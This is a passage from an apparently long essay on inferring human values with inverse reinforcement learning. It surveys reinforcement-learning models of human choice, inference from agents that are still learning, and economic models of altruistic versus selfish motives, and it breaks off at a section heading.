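Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, tested how well reinforcement learning predicts people's choices. They recorded 862 people choosing repeatedly among four options whose rewards drifted over time, and looked for the model that best predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The best conventional reinforcement learning model was right 60.6 per cent of the time, and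 a flexible neural network with a richer memory of the past 68.3 per cent. To test whether the learning equations explained this gap, they replaced them with small neural networks that could learn any equation but still had to summarise the past in the same few numbers. This version was right only 60.8 per cent of the time, so the gap seems to arise because people remember more than a running score for each option.

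*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* suggests that people simply replace the old value of the option they have just chosen with the latest reward, instead of averaging the two. The models that fitted best in a similar four-option task worked this way.

The brain evidence has exceptions as well. Dudhabhate and Costa point out that many dopamine neurons do not signal prediction errors. In some experiments, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The original theory does not predict this, although a modified version can. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn more from each reward when the rewards are further apart. So over a fixed period, they learn about the same amount however many rewards they get, while the standard theory predicts that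 more rewards produce more learning.

Rewards clearly affect what people do next, but the evidence does not support the idea that each person keeps an average reward for every action and simply acts on it. The result about habits is the most difficult for an observer trying to infer values, because someone may repeat an action only because they have done it many times before.

### Whether a learning signal is what a person values

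If neuroscientists could measure the signal that a person's brain learns from, an observer would no longer need to infer a reward function from behaviour. But it is doubtful that this signal would be the right target.

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin defines a human reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain things as good or bad for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some social interactions would have positive values, and injury and illness negative ones. People learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends because of how these relate to the innate rewards. In this sense, the reward function describes a person's most fundamental values, while their other values depend on circumstances.

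Butlin tests the idea by asking whether a life with a lot of reward would be good for the person living it. Such a life might include plenty of food, close relationships and little physical suffering. It could also include learning, if making progress is itself rewarding, as some researchers believe. Achievement and excellence are harder to explain, though other innate rewards might do so.

There are several reasons to doubt that a reward function captures what a person values. The reward signal arises inside the brain, so direct stimulation might make it very high in a life where nothing worthwhile happens. Different learning systems may also use different reward functions, in which case a person has no single reward function to find. And if reinforcement learning is a poor model of how people come to value things, they may have no reward function at all. The findings of Collins and of Eckstein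 and colleagues make this last possibility harder to dismiss.

In addiction, what a person has learned to pursue might differ greatly from what they value. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a disputed theory in which addiction results from prediction errors that have no limit. Normally the error shrinks as the brain comes to expect the reward. If a drug produced an error of 1 every time, a learner with α at 0.2 would raise the drug's learned value by 0.2 with each dose, without limit. The drug would then have the highest learned value, even if the person desperately wanted to give it up.

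*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that rewarding an artificial agent for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, and that the agent may come to seek out rubbish without caring about the reward signal. People may be similar. Ana may have learned to cook because her parents praised her, but now care about good food and not about praise. A scientist who traced her cooking back to the praise would have explained how she came to value cooking, but would be wrong to infer that she values praise now.

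### Inferring rewards from someone who is still learning

If people are often still learning, an observer should take this into account, and watching them learn may even help reveal what they value. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, recall that Russell asked in his 1998 abstract whether an observer could find the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". If someone has already settled on a favourite restaurant, their choices show only that it is the favourite, but how long they took to give up on the others may show how much worse those were.

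Guo and colleagues study bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The observer sees the choices but not the rewards. In one learning rule, the learner tries every remaining option in turn and drops any whose average reward so far is too far below the best one's. The permitted gap shrinks as the learner gathers more evidence. For 1,000 choices with rewards between 0 and 1, it is about 0.74 after 100 tries of each option and 0.37 after 400. An observer who knows the rule can therefore use the time at which the learner drops an option to estimate how far behind it was.

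This works only if the learner's behaviour depends on the size of the difference. Guo and colleagues give the counterexample of someone who tries options at random for a fixed period and then sticks with whichever did best. That person's choices show which option did best but not by how much. They also prove that, even with a suitable learning rule, the error in estimating an option's reward shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of times the learner tries it. People who learn efficiently soon stop trying bad options, so their behaviour reveals little about how bad those options are.

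In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues (2026) ask how much an observer can infer about a learner's preferences without knowing the exact learning rule. They first assume only that the learner has vanishing regret. Regret is the total reward a learner has missed by not taking the best action from the start, and it counts as vanishing if the average per choice falls towards zero.

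An observer can recover such a learner's best action simply by predicting at each step that it is the one the learner took last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is then at most 1 more than the learner's. But no method can be sure of recovering the full reward function. Someone who has soup every day from the beginning has no regret, whether soup is the only food they like or they like every food equally. The observer's estimate must be far from at least one of these two reward functions, no matter how long the observer watches.

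Abdel Sadek and colleagues then consider a learner who converges to Boltzmann-rational choice. This person's estimates of the rewards approach the true values, but they keep making mistakes. Once the sum of the rewards is fixed, the observer can therefore calculate the rewards from how often the person takes each action, as in the earlier example of tea and coffee.

Choices made early in learning bias the estimate, but the bias shrinks as the observer sees more choices. Suppose a new tea drinker picks tea on 5 of the first 10 mornings and on 80 per cent of mornings after that. With β at 1, the true reward gap is 1.39. After 100 mornings, the observer has seen tea chosen 77 times and estimates the gap at 1.21. After 1,000 mornings, the estimate is 1.37.

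Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error falls towards zero in this way if the person learns fast enough and does not take any action too rarely. They prove a similar result for tasks with many states, although the observer learns little about states the person seldom visits. A guarantee for another measure of error, which compares the choice probabilities implied by the true and inferred rewards, is still a conjecture. The approach also requires the observer to know β and the person to eventually estimate every reward correctly. The researchers acknowledge that real people may never do this.

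When people are wrong about what they would enjoy, an observer of their choices may recover only what they believe they would enjoy. After one bad meal, Ana might spend years avoiding a restaurant she would like. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to infer such beliefs in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*. They study learners whose probability of choosing an option roughly matches how likely they think it is to be the best. In the ideal case, an observer who knows these probabilities and the learner's uncertainty can calculate exactly how much better the learner believes one option is than another.

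The calculation becomes less reliable as the learner comes to choose one option almost every time. In one version of the model, with two equally uncertain options, choosing one of them 80 per cent of the time implies that the learner believes it is better by 1.7 times the uncertainty (measured as a standard deviation). The believed gap rises to 4.7 times the uncertainty at 99 per cent and 6.2 times at 99.9 per cent. An observer would need hundreds of choices to tell 99 per cent from 99.9 per cent, and the learner's beliefs could change in the meantime. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the learner is still exploring.

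Other methods deal with longer tasks by looking at how a policy changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) looks for the reward that would explain each successive update to the learner's policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses only states and actions, but assumes that the learning rate is small and that the observer knows it. This is reasonable for a computer program whose settings are on file, but nobody has a record of Ana's learning rate.

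A machine can be less helpful if it ignores that a person is still learning what they like. Chan and colleagues imagine a person who asks for an option and a robot that decides which option to provide. If the person already knows what they like and makes only random mistakes, the robot can simply provide whatever they ask for most often. But if the person is learning, and always asks for the option with the best average reward so far, an unlucky first experience of a good option may put them off it. They keep asking for the other one, the robot interprets the repetition as a preference, and the two of them may never try the better option again. A robot that accounts for the person's learning starts by giving them some experience of each option, then observes what they ask for before acting on their requests.

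Chan and colleagues also found that the best learners are not always the easiest to help. A person who repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure never stops returning to bad options. But when every outcome is either a success or a failure, the robot can infer from each choice whether the previous one succeeded. With the right robot, the pair can do as well as the best possible learner.

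### Cooperation as a habit

Learning can also make a selfish person look altruistic. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Selfish players who expect to play each other many more times have a reason to cooperate, because each can reward the other's cooperation later. They have no such reason in the last round or in a single anonymous game between strangers, yet people often cooperate in both cases.

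Concern for the other player would explain this, but so would habit. At the start of a long relationship, people may cooperate because they have thought ahead and expect to benefit. As the rewards arrive, the learned value of cooperating rises, and habit gradually replaces planning. The habit does not include the reason for cooperating, so it can continue after the reason has gone.

Suppose Ana does not care about Ben, so her λ is zero. Each evening she can pass him an onion or keep it, and keeping it is always worth 1 to her. For 20 evenings Ben returns the favour, which makes passing worth 3. On the first two evenings Ana passes the onion because she has reasoned that she will gain more than by keeping it. With a learning rate of 0.2, those two evenings raise the learned value of passing from zero to 1.08. This is more than the value of keeping, so habit is enough to make her pass the onion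 from then on. After 20 evenings the learned value is 2.97. Then Ben stops returning the favour, and passing is worth −1 to Ana.

| Evening with no favour in return | Learned value of passing | Ana's choice | Learned value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.97 | Pass | 2.17 |
| 2 | 2.17 | Pass | 1.54 |
| 3 | 1.54 | Pass | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.03 | Pass | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.62 | Keep | 0.62 |

Ana helps Ben on four evenings. Each time she gets −1 instead of the 1 she could have had, a loss of 2. If an onion is worth 5 to Ben, an observer who assumes that Ana chooses optimally will conclude from these evenings that her λ is at least 0.4, when it is actually zero.

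On the fifth evening, Ana stops helping although the costs and benefits are the same as the night before. This is a clue to the observer that her helping was learned, because a fixed concern for Ben would not explain the change. But the observer might have to wait much longer for this clue. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a long history of returned favours, Ana would help at a loss for 14 evenings. If her habit strengthened with every repetition regardless of the outcome, as Collins's results suggest, she would keep helping until working memory or planning overrode the habit.

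This explanation of cooperation is plausible, but the evidence that habits control social behaviour is largely indirect. Experiments can test the explanation's predictions. Ana should also cooperate with Ben in unfamiliar games if her habit is tied to him, or with strangers in the same game if it is tied to the game. In both cases, a longer run of rewarded cooperation should make her less likely to defect as the end approaches.

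### When observers mistake a means for an end

People also learn how to behave by watching others, and this could spread altruism even among people who began with selfish motives. The benefits of cooperation often come later, through trust and a good reputation. A newcomer who watches Ana pass Ben an onion sees his pleasure immediately but may not be there when he repays her. To the newcomer, pleasing Ben looks like Ana's goal, when for her it was only a way to get something in return.

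A newcomer who adopts this apparent goal will help people even when no repayment is likely. This may still benefit the newcomer on average, if most encounters are with people they will meet again. So an observer can wrongly infer altruism and, by acting on that inference, become more altruistic than the person they watched. A machine that made the same mistake while working for the selfish Ana would keep giving away her onions after Ben had stopped returning the favour.

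This account requires people to infer rewards from other people's actions, and there is experimental evidence that they can. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, 43 people watched two other players choose among three slot machines while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Each machine gave out three foods with different probabilities. The participants knew which foods each player liked and saw which machine the player chose, but not which food came out. One player had similar tastes to the participant and the other had very different ones. On a third of the trials, the participants chose a machine for themselves, knowing they might have to eat the food it gave out.

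Participants found their own best machine about equally often whether they had watched a player with similar tastes or one with different tastes, although they picked the worst machine more often after watching the player with different tastes. Copying that player would have led them to do badly, while copying the similar player would have worked. A model in which participants worked out what each machine gave and then applied their own tastes fitted their choices better than models of imitation, even when the imitation model could reverse the choices of the dissimilar player.

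As participants watched, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much the chosen machine was worth to the player, but no region tracked how much it was worth to the participant. Participants whose brain activity tracked the dissimilar player's values more closely tended to make better choices for themselves (correlation 0.39).

The players were computer programs that learned by reinforcement, though the participants believed they were people. Participants learned from them even though the programs started with no information about which machine was best. The task was easier than inferring someone's values because the participants already knew the players' preferences and had to infer only what the machines gave out. An observer of Ana usually knows what her actions lead to and has to infer what she wants.

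The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that people adopt the goals they infer. The participants kept the other player's tastes separate from their own and used what they learned to get the food they liked themselves. For altruism to spread by observation, people would have to treat a partner's happiness differently from a taste in snacks, which this experiment did not test.

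## Why one helpful act fits both selfish and altruistic rewards

Some of Ana's help for Ben may be a habit from when he returned her favours. But even if she decides afresh each evening, and the observer knows exactly how her rewards produce her choices, a selfish reward and an altruistic one can lead her to share at the same rate.

### Ana shares on four evenings in five

Sharing an onion costs Ana 3 and gives Ben 5. She is Boltzmann-rational with β at 1, and she shares 80 per cent of the time. Let λ be her weight on Ben's own reward, and let w be any private benefit she gets from sharing, such as a good feeling or a favour in return. If keeping the onion is worth zero to her, sharing is worth −3 + 5λ + w. This must equal ln 4, or 1.39, to produce the 80–20 split, so

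5λ + w = 4.39

The observer has one equation and two unknowns. These are some of the answers that fit:

| Ben's benefit | Weight on Ben (λ) | Private benefit (w) | A description of Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0 | She cares about Ben nearly as much as herself |
| 5 | 0.40 | 2.39 | She has mixed motives |
| 5 | 0 | 4.39 | She shares only for what she gets out of it |
| 5 | −0.20 | 5.39 | She resents Ben's good fortune but gains a lot by sharing |
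| 10 | 0.44 | 0 | She cares about Ben half as much as in the first row, and he needs the onion more |

Every row predicts sharing on exactly 80 per cent of evenings, so data from a thousand more evenings of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the total, 4.39. Potential shaping does not contribute to this ambiguity, because the choice takes a single step. The fourth row deserves consideration because Villin and Dimitrakakis warn that the same behaviour could come from a wish to help, harm or manipulate someone. For example, Ana might feed Ben to keep him in her debt.

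The last row applies when the observer doesn't know how much Ben gains. Laboratory experiments avoid part of this problem by paying people in money. This makes the amounts known, but a dollar may still matter more to one person than to another.

The private benefit w could be several different things, and Ana's concern for Ben could also take more than one form. Economists have written formulas for most of these possibilities.

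### Caring about the result or about the giving

A constant λ is the simplest way to model concern for others. For larger groups, Villin and Dimitrakakis multiply λ by the average of the other people's own rewards. If Ana had two flatmates and a λ of 0.88, each flatmate's own reward would have a weight of 0.44.

Warm glow is satisfaction from the act of giving, whatever good it does. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, put it into a formal model of donations to charity, alongside ordinary altruism. EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow*, a teaching summary of that work, distinguishes three kinds of donor by what their utility (the economists' word for total reward) depends on:

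- A **pure altruist** has U(x, Y), where x is what the donor consumes and Y is the total amount the charity receives from everyone.
- An **egoistic** donor has U(x, g), where g is the donor's own gift.
- An **impure altruist** has U(x, g, Y).

The impure altruist's gift counts twice, once for the pleasure of giving it and once as part of the total. In Ana's case, the simplest version of the third formula is

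Ana's total reward = her own outcomes + λ × Ben's own reward + w if she shares

A pure altruist would be just as happy if a neighbour fed Ben, while an egoistic donor would have missed the chance to give. *Why Do People Give* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017) points out that donors' motives affect how they respond to changes. But on an ordinary evening, Ana is the only person who can help, so both motives lead to the same act.

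### Dislike of inequality

Ana may share because she is uncomfortable having much more than Ben. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed a formula for this. For two people it is

Ana's total reward = x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0)

Here x is Ana's payoff and y is Ben's. The number a measures how much she minds being behind, and b how much she minds being ahead. (Fehr and Schmidt write α and β, but their β is unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann rule.) They assume that a is at least as large as b, because people seem to mind being behind more, and they keep b between 0 and 1. When b is 0.5, someone who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. When b is 1, that person would throw a dollar away to narrow the gap, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They believe that some people enjoy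 being ahead, which would make b negative, but they leave such people out of the model because they have almost no effect on the results of the experiments it is meant to explain.

Suppose Ana starts with 10 and Ben with nothing. Sharing leaves them with 7 and 5, so the gap falls from 10 to 2. Ana loses 3 from her own share and gains 8b from the smaller gap. If b is 0.55, her net gain is about the 1.39 required for her to share on 80 per cent of evenings, even though she has no concern for Ben's dinner in itself.

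As long as Ana stays ahead, an observer cannot distinguish this motive from concern for Ben by her behaviour, because the formula rearranges to (1 − b)x + by, a weighted sum of the two payoffs. With b at 0.55, Ben's payoff has a weight of 0.55 and Ana's has 0.45, whereas the earlier formula gave his a weight of 0.88 and hers a weight of 1. The weights are not directly comparable between the two formulas, because they scale her own payoff differently while β stays at 1.

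The motives lead to different behaviour when sharing would leave Ana with less than Ben. If both start with 10, sharing leaves her with 7 and Ben with 15. If Ana dislikes inequality, she would share less than once in a thousand evenings.

Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), complain that earlier experiments rarely included such cases. In nearly all of them, the only efficient way to help someone also reduced inequality, so the results could not show which of the two people wanted. Their own model lets the weight on the other person vary:

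Ana's total reward = (1 − k) × her payoff + k × Ben's payoff

The weight k depends on whether Ana is ahead of Ben or behind him, and it falls if Ben has behaved badly. Dislike of inequality is the special case in which k is positive when she is ahead and negative when she is behind. If k is positive in both cases but larger when she is ahead, she wants everyone to do well, especially whoever has least.

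Charness and Rabin collected 1,697 decisions from 467 people in 29 games. People put a large weight on the other person's payoff when they were ahead and a weight close to zero when they were behind. They reduced the weight, sometimes below zero, after the other person had mistreated them. About half were willing to help someone at a small cost even when this increased inequality, which is evidence against dislike of inequality being the main reason for helping. But people differed, and Charness and Rabin do not think they have disproved that explanation. An observer who assumes a single fixed λ would estimate a different value depending on who was ahead and how Ben had behaved.

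Fehr and Schmidt also show that fair-minded people can look selfish, because how much someone gives depends partly on who else is playing. In some games with a shared pot, one selfish player can lead everyone else to contribute nothing, even if the others care a lot about equality. If players can punish those who give nothing, a few people who dislike inequality can make it worthwhile for a selfish majority to contribute.

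### Favours and reputation

If Ana expects Ben to repay her, w is the discounted value of the favour:

w = γ × (chance that he repays her tomorrow) × (value of the favour)

With γ at 0.9, a guaranteed favour worth 4.88 has a discounted value of 4.39, the amount required. The favour is a later reward that sharing leads to, rather than a reward for the act itself. An observer who treats each evening as a separate task will wrongly count it as something Ana enjoys about sharing.

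Other people's opinions can also reward her. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), model someone who chooses how much to help, a, so as to maximise

(v + m × y) × a − C(a) + μ₁ × E(v | a, y) − μ₂ × E(m | a, y)

The first two terms are the direct benefits and costs. Here v is how much the person values contributing, m is how much they value money, y is the payment for each unit of help and C(a) is the cost of helping. The last two terms are about reputation. E(v | a, y) is onlookers' estimate of the person's generosity after seeing the help and the payment, and E(m | a, y) is their estimate of the person's greed. The multipliers μ₁ and μ₂ grow with how visible the act is and how much the person cares about appearing generous and not greedy.

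Suppose Ana cares nothing for Ben, but her neighbours rate her generosity 2 points higher when she shares than when she doesn't. A μ₁ of about 2.2 then gives the required 4.39. Much like the IRL observer, her neighbours infer her values from her behaviour, and she benefits when they conclude that she is generous.

This makes w unstable. Suppose someone offers Ana 1 for each onion she shares. The neighbours begin to suspect that she is doing it for the money, so sharing raises their estimate by only 1 point. Sharing is now worth −3 + 1 + 2.2 = 0.2, and she shares on 55 per cent of evenings instead of 80. An observer who assumed that the payment only adds to the reward for sharing would have predicted an increase. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study in which schoolchildren collecting for charity brought in less money when they were paid according to how much they collected.

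Helping in secret does not rule this motive out, because people may also want to think well of themselves. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Dana and colleagues in which many apparent altruists, given the option not to find out how their decisions affected others, took it and then chose selfishly. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that behaviour reflects an unobservable mix of intrinsic, material and reputational motives, which the observer has to infer from choices and their context.

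### Guilt and pressure

Ana may also share because refusing would be unpleasant. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Guilt in Games*, define guilt by what the other person expected:

Ana's total reward = her payoff − θ × (how far she lets Ben down)

She lets Ben down when he gets less than he expected, not counting any shortfall she could not have prevented. Because she shares on 80 per cent of evenings, Ben expects 0.8 × 5 = 4 on average, so keeping the onion lets him down by 4. If her sensitivity to guilt, θ, is 1.1, avoiding this is worth 4.39 to her. If Ben expected nothing, she would feel no guilt and would share on only 5 per cent of evenings.

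Battigalli and Dufwenberg also describe a person who dislikes only being blamed. Suppose either of two people can steal 2 dollars from a third, who will find the purse empty but won't know who took the money. With a θ of 1.5, someone who feels guilt about the loss itself won't steal, because the guilt (1.5 × 2 = 3) outweighs the 2 dollars. Someone who minds only the blame may steal, because the victim will suspect both people equally, and half the blame (1.5) is less than the 2 dollars.

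DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, give a formula for the discomfort of refusing someone who asks in person:

cost of pressure = S × (gₛ − g) if the gift g is smaller than gₛ, and zero otherwise

Here gₛ is the smallest gift that removes the discomfort, and S is the strength of the pressure. They fitted a model containing this cost to data from a door-to-door collection near Chicago, in which some households were warned and could avoid the collector. The cost of giving nothing was about $3.75 for a local children's hospital and $1.44 for a charity from another state. They estimate that three-quarters of the people approached had no altruism towards the charities, and that half of the donors would have preferred not to meet the collector. Even someone who dislikes a charity may give to it under enough pressure.

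Warm glow and pressure can lead to the same choices, even though warm glow makes the giver better off and pressure makes her worse off. If Ana gets a warm glow of 4.39 from sharing, then sharing is worth 1.39 to her and keeping the onion is worth zero. If she instead feels pressure worth 4.39, sharing is worth −3 and keeping is worth −4.39. The gap is 1.39 in both cases, so she shares equally often. But an average evening is worth 1.11 to her with warm glow and −3.28 under pressure, when she would be better off if Ben never asked. An observer who sees only her choices after Ben asks cannot tell which case applies, because subtracting 4.39 from both options changes neither probability.

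### Whether every act is ultimately selfish

Some thinkers would settle the value of λ without looking at Ana's behaviour. Psychological egoism is the claim that each person's only ultimate aim is their own welfare. If it is true, anything that looks like a λ is really a w. Because the claim is only about ultimate aims, an egoist can agree that Ana wants Ben to eat, as long as she wants it as a means to her own welfare. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln was defending this view when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. Lincoln reportedly explained that he would otherwise have had no peace of mind all day.

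The best case for egoism starts with the observation that seemingly generous acts often turn out to have selfish motives. Rewards and punishments are also effective at getting people to do things, including teaching children to be kind. Egoism explains all behaviour with one kind of motive, and it can fit any record of Ana's sharing because w can take whatever value the record requires.

That flexibility is also a weakness, because a theory that would fit any record gains little support from fitting this one. Simplicity is at most a reason to choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well. As for upbringing, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which children as young as 14 months spontaneously helped someone who seemed to need it. Children that young have had little time to learn that helping brings rewards, although an egoist could reply that they were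 born expecting it to. Even if people first learn to help for rewards, they may later want to help for its own sake, just as Ana may have learned to cook for praise and now care about the food.

The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler argued that pleasure usually depends on wanting something else first. People enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because they have an appetite for food. Similarly, feeding Ben would hardly give Ana a warm glow unless she already wanted him to eat. This is a good reason to doubt that warm glow can always explain helping without concern for others, but it does not refute egoism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) notes that the prior desire may be about the helper. For example, Ana might enjoy feeding Ben because it makes her feel powerful.

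The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues tested egoism with experiments. They had found that people who feel more empathy for someone in need help more, and they compared an altruistic explanation with several selfish ones. Each selfish explanation amounts to a particular source of w, so helping should decline when the experimenters remove that source:

| Selfish explanation | What Batson and colleagues did or observed | Result among people with high empathy |
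|---|---|---|
| To stop their own distress | Gave them an easy way to escape without helping | They helped as much as before |
| To avoid other people's disapproval | Let them believe that their choice was secret | They helped as much as before |
| To avoid guilt | Told them that few others had volunteered, to make refusing feel more excusable | They helped as much as before |
| To feel good about having helped | Recorded their mood | It depended on whether the person still needed help, and not on who gave it |

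The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these results "very bad news for psychological egoism". However, participants may not have believed that leaving the room would end their distress, though a later experiment on this point also supported Batson. Egoists can also propose a private benefit that nobody has tested yet. But they claim that every ultimate aim is selfish, which a single exception would refute, so they have to explain away all of these results.

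Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argue that natural selection would have favoured parents with an altruistic desire, perhaps alongside a selfish one, because selfish motivation involves extra steps that can each fail. A parent who simply wants the child to do well needs only to notice that something is wrong. A selfish parent must also feel distress, feel enough of it, and believe that helping is the best way to relieve it. This argument is weaker than Batson's evidence. Evolution often provides no back-up, which is why humans have only one liver, and it often works through feelings, as when fear makes people run from danger. A strong selfish mechanism with several steps might also produce more care than a direct but weak desire for the child's good.

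These objections do not refute a more modest view, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka called predominant egoism. On this view, people rarely act unselfishly, and they do so mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others is large, or when they are helping family, friends or favourite causes. A small positive λ towards strangers and a larger one towards friends and family would produce much the same pattern. With a λ of 0.1, someone would give up 1 unit only if it brought the other person more than 10 units.

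### Whose reward it is and what it is about

Ana can act on a desire of her own that is not about herself. This undermines a popular argument for egoism, which needs no evidence and holds that Ana is always trying to satisfy herself because she acts on her own desires. Butler saw the mistake in 1726, and later philosophers have restated his point. Bernard Williams distinguished wanting one's desire to be satisfied, which means only wanting the thing desired to happen, from wanting one's own satisfaction. Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, likewise argues that Butler's case depends on being clear about the object of a desire.

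The same mistake is easy to make with IRL. The inferred reward is Ana's in the sense that it explains her choices, but if her λ is 0.88, part of that reward is about Ben. Selfish and altruistic people both maximise their total reward, so saying that Ana does so doesn't show which she is.

IRL can investigate which outcomes Ana's reward is about. One test is whether she would share more or less often if Ben's benefit changed while everything that happened to her stayed the same. A λ above zero implies that she would share more when he gained more, whereas a fixed w implies no change. Her reward needn't be purely selfish or purely altruistic. A wish to see Ben suffer is about someone else's welfare but is hardly altruistic. Some desires are about nobody's welfare, as in Williams's example of a madman who wants chimpanzees to hold a tea party in a cathedral.

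The mathematics does not determine where to draw the line between the two parts of Ana's reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis let a person's own reward depend on the situation and on that person's action, so Ana's warm glow from sharing counts as part of her own reward. Her pleasure at seeing Ben well fed could also count, if the description of the situation includes whether he has eaten.

IRL has more trouble identifying ultimate aims. Suppose Ana's mood rises by 0.88 for every unit of good that Ben receives, and she helps him only to improve her mood. She will then behave exactly like someone with a λ of 0.88, even when his benefit varies. Their behaviour would differ only if her mood stopped depending on his dinner, for example if she could take a pill that gave her the same pleasure while Ben went hungry. If she wanted only the pleasure, she would take the pill and keep the onion. If she never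 faces such a choice, her behaviour cannot show whether Ben's dinner is her goal or only a means to her pleasure.

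## Evidence that tells motives for helping apart

Suppose Ben has been ill, so an onion now benefits him by 10 instead of 5. Ana still loses 3 by sharing. If she shares because she cares about him, with a λ of 0.88, sharing is now worth −3 + 8.8 = 5.8 to her, and she shares on more than 99 per cent of evenings. If she shares for a warm glow of 4.39, nothing that matters to her has changed, so she still shares on 80 per cent. An Ana with mixed motives (a λ of 0.4 and a private benefit of 2.39) shares on 97 per cent, and an Ana who resents Ben's good fortune (a λ of −0.2) shares on only 60 per cent.

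The observer now has two equations for the two unknowns. Subtracting one from the other gives λ as the change in Ana's log-odds of sharing divided by 5. Twenty evenings would be enough to separate the extreme cases. The altruist would have a 94 per cent chance of sharing on all twenty, and the warm-glow giver about a 1 per cent chance.

This works only if Ana's private benefit stays the same when Ben falls ill, but he may be more grateful and repay her with a bigger favour. Her guilt at refusing could also change. If Ben knows how much good an onion would do him, refusing lets him down by 8 instead of 4, and if Ana cares only about avoiding guilt, she will also share on more than 99 per cent of evenings. The observer therefore needs to change how much sharing would satisfy one motive without changing how much it would satisfy the others.

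The table shows how often Ana would share after four such changes. Each column describes a version of her who has only one reason to share and does so on 80 per cent of evenings before any change. The figures assume that Ben repays any onion he knows came from her.

| Change | Concern for Ben | Warm glow | Expected favour | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An onion does Ben twice as much good, but only Ana knows | over 99% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
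| Ben is moving out in the morning | 80% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| A neighbour will feed Ben if Ana doesn't | 5% | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Ben expects nothing and will never learn who left the onion | 80% | 80% | 5% | 5% |

No two columns match, so an observer who could make all four changes would know which of these motives Ana had. Making the sacrifice larger would be much less informative. In-Mind's *Altruism* gives the example of soldiers who dive on a grenade to save their comrades. They may want to escape the guilt of letting others die or to win admiration, or they may have misjudged the danger.

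### Changing what a gift achieves

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran an experiment very close to the first row of the table. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner, so nobody could expect a favour in return. A token was worth 1 to 4 points, often more to one person than to the other, and a point was worth 10 cents. Each student made 8 or 11 decisions, and the experimenters carried out one, chosen at random.

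Three of the decisions involved 60 tokens:

| Points per token kept | Points per token passed | Average tokens passed | Average payment to partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12.7 | $1.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 14.6 | $1.46 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.4 | $3.88 |

In the last two rows, passing a token costs the giver 10 cents, but the partner gains twice as much in the last row. The students passed a third more tokens there. Someone who enjoys giving up tokens regardless of how much the partner gains would have passed the same number in both rows, so a fixed warm glow cannot explain the increase, though one that grows with the partner's gain could.

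The averages combine students who behaved very differently. About 23 per cent always kept everything, and 6 per cent always gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them. Another 14 per cent always made the two payoffs equal, so they passed 30 of the 60 tokens when a token was worth 1 point to each person, but 20 when it was worth 2 points to the partner. An observer who counted only an increase in giving as a sign of concern would wrongly conclude that these students did not care what their partner received.

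Andreoni and Miller mainly wanted to know whether any stable reward function could explain each student's choices. No such function fits someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Only 18 of the 176 students broke any of the consistency rules, and only three did so seriously. When a computer made the same eight decisions at random, it broke the rules 78 per cent of the time. The students' consistency is encouraging for IRL, which needs a stable reward to infer, but it doesn't separate selfish from altruistic motives, because a student who helped only for the pleasure of seeing the partner do well would also be consistent.

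Some students gave up money to make their partner worse off. In an extra task, 34 of them faced fixed divisions of the tokens and chose only how much each token was worth, up to 10 cents. In one division the student held 10 tokens and the partner 130, so the full value paid them $1 and $13. A purely selfish person would always choose the full value, but eight students chose a lower one at least once, usually when they had fewer tokens than their partner.

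The students may also have wanted to look generous to the experimenters. They gave away 23 per cent of their money when a token was worth the same to both people. Andreoni and Miller cite two studies with stricter secrecy in which people gave 9 and 15 per cent, although those studies may have differed in other ways.

The effect of price on giving seems well established. In *Giving according to GARP*, a review of the original experiment and its influence, Eckel (2021) concludes that people respond to the price of giving much as they respond to the price of goods. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits extended the experiment's design to study individual preferences in more detail.

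An experimenter can separate warm glow from concern for the partner by having someone else help the partner first, as the neighbour does in the table. A pure altruist should then give less. When economists added such transfers to Andreoni and Miller's design, a purely altruistic reward function could explain the choices of 40 per cent of participants, and one that also rewarded the act of giving could explain 66 per cent. The more flexible function was bound to fit at least as many people, but the size of the increase suggests that many participants valued giving as well as its result.

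### Offering a way out

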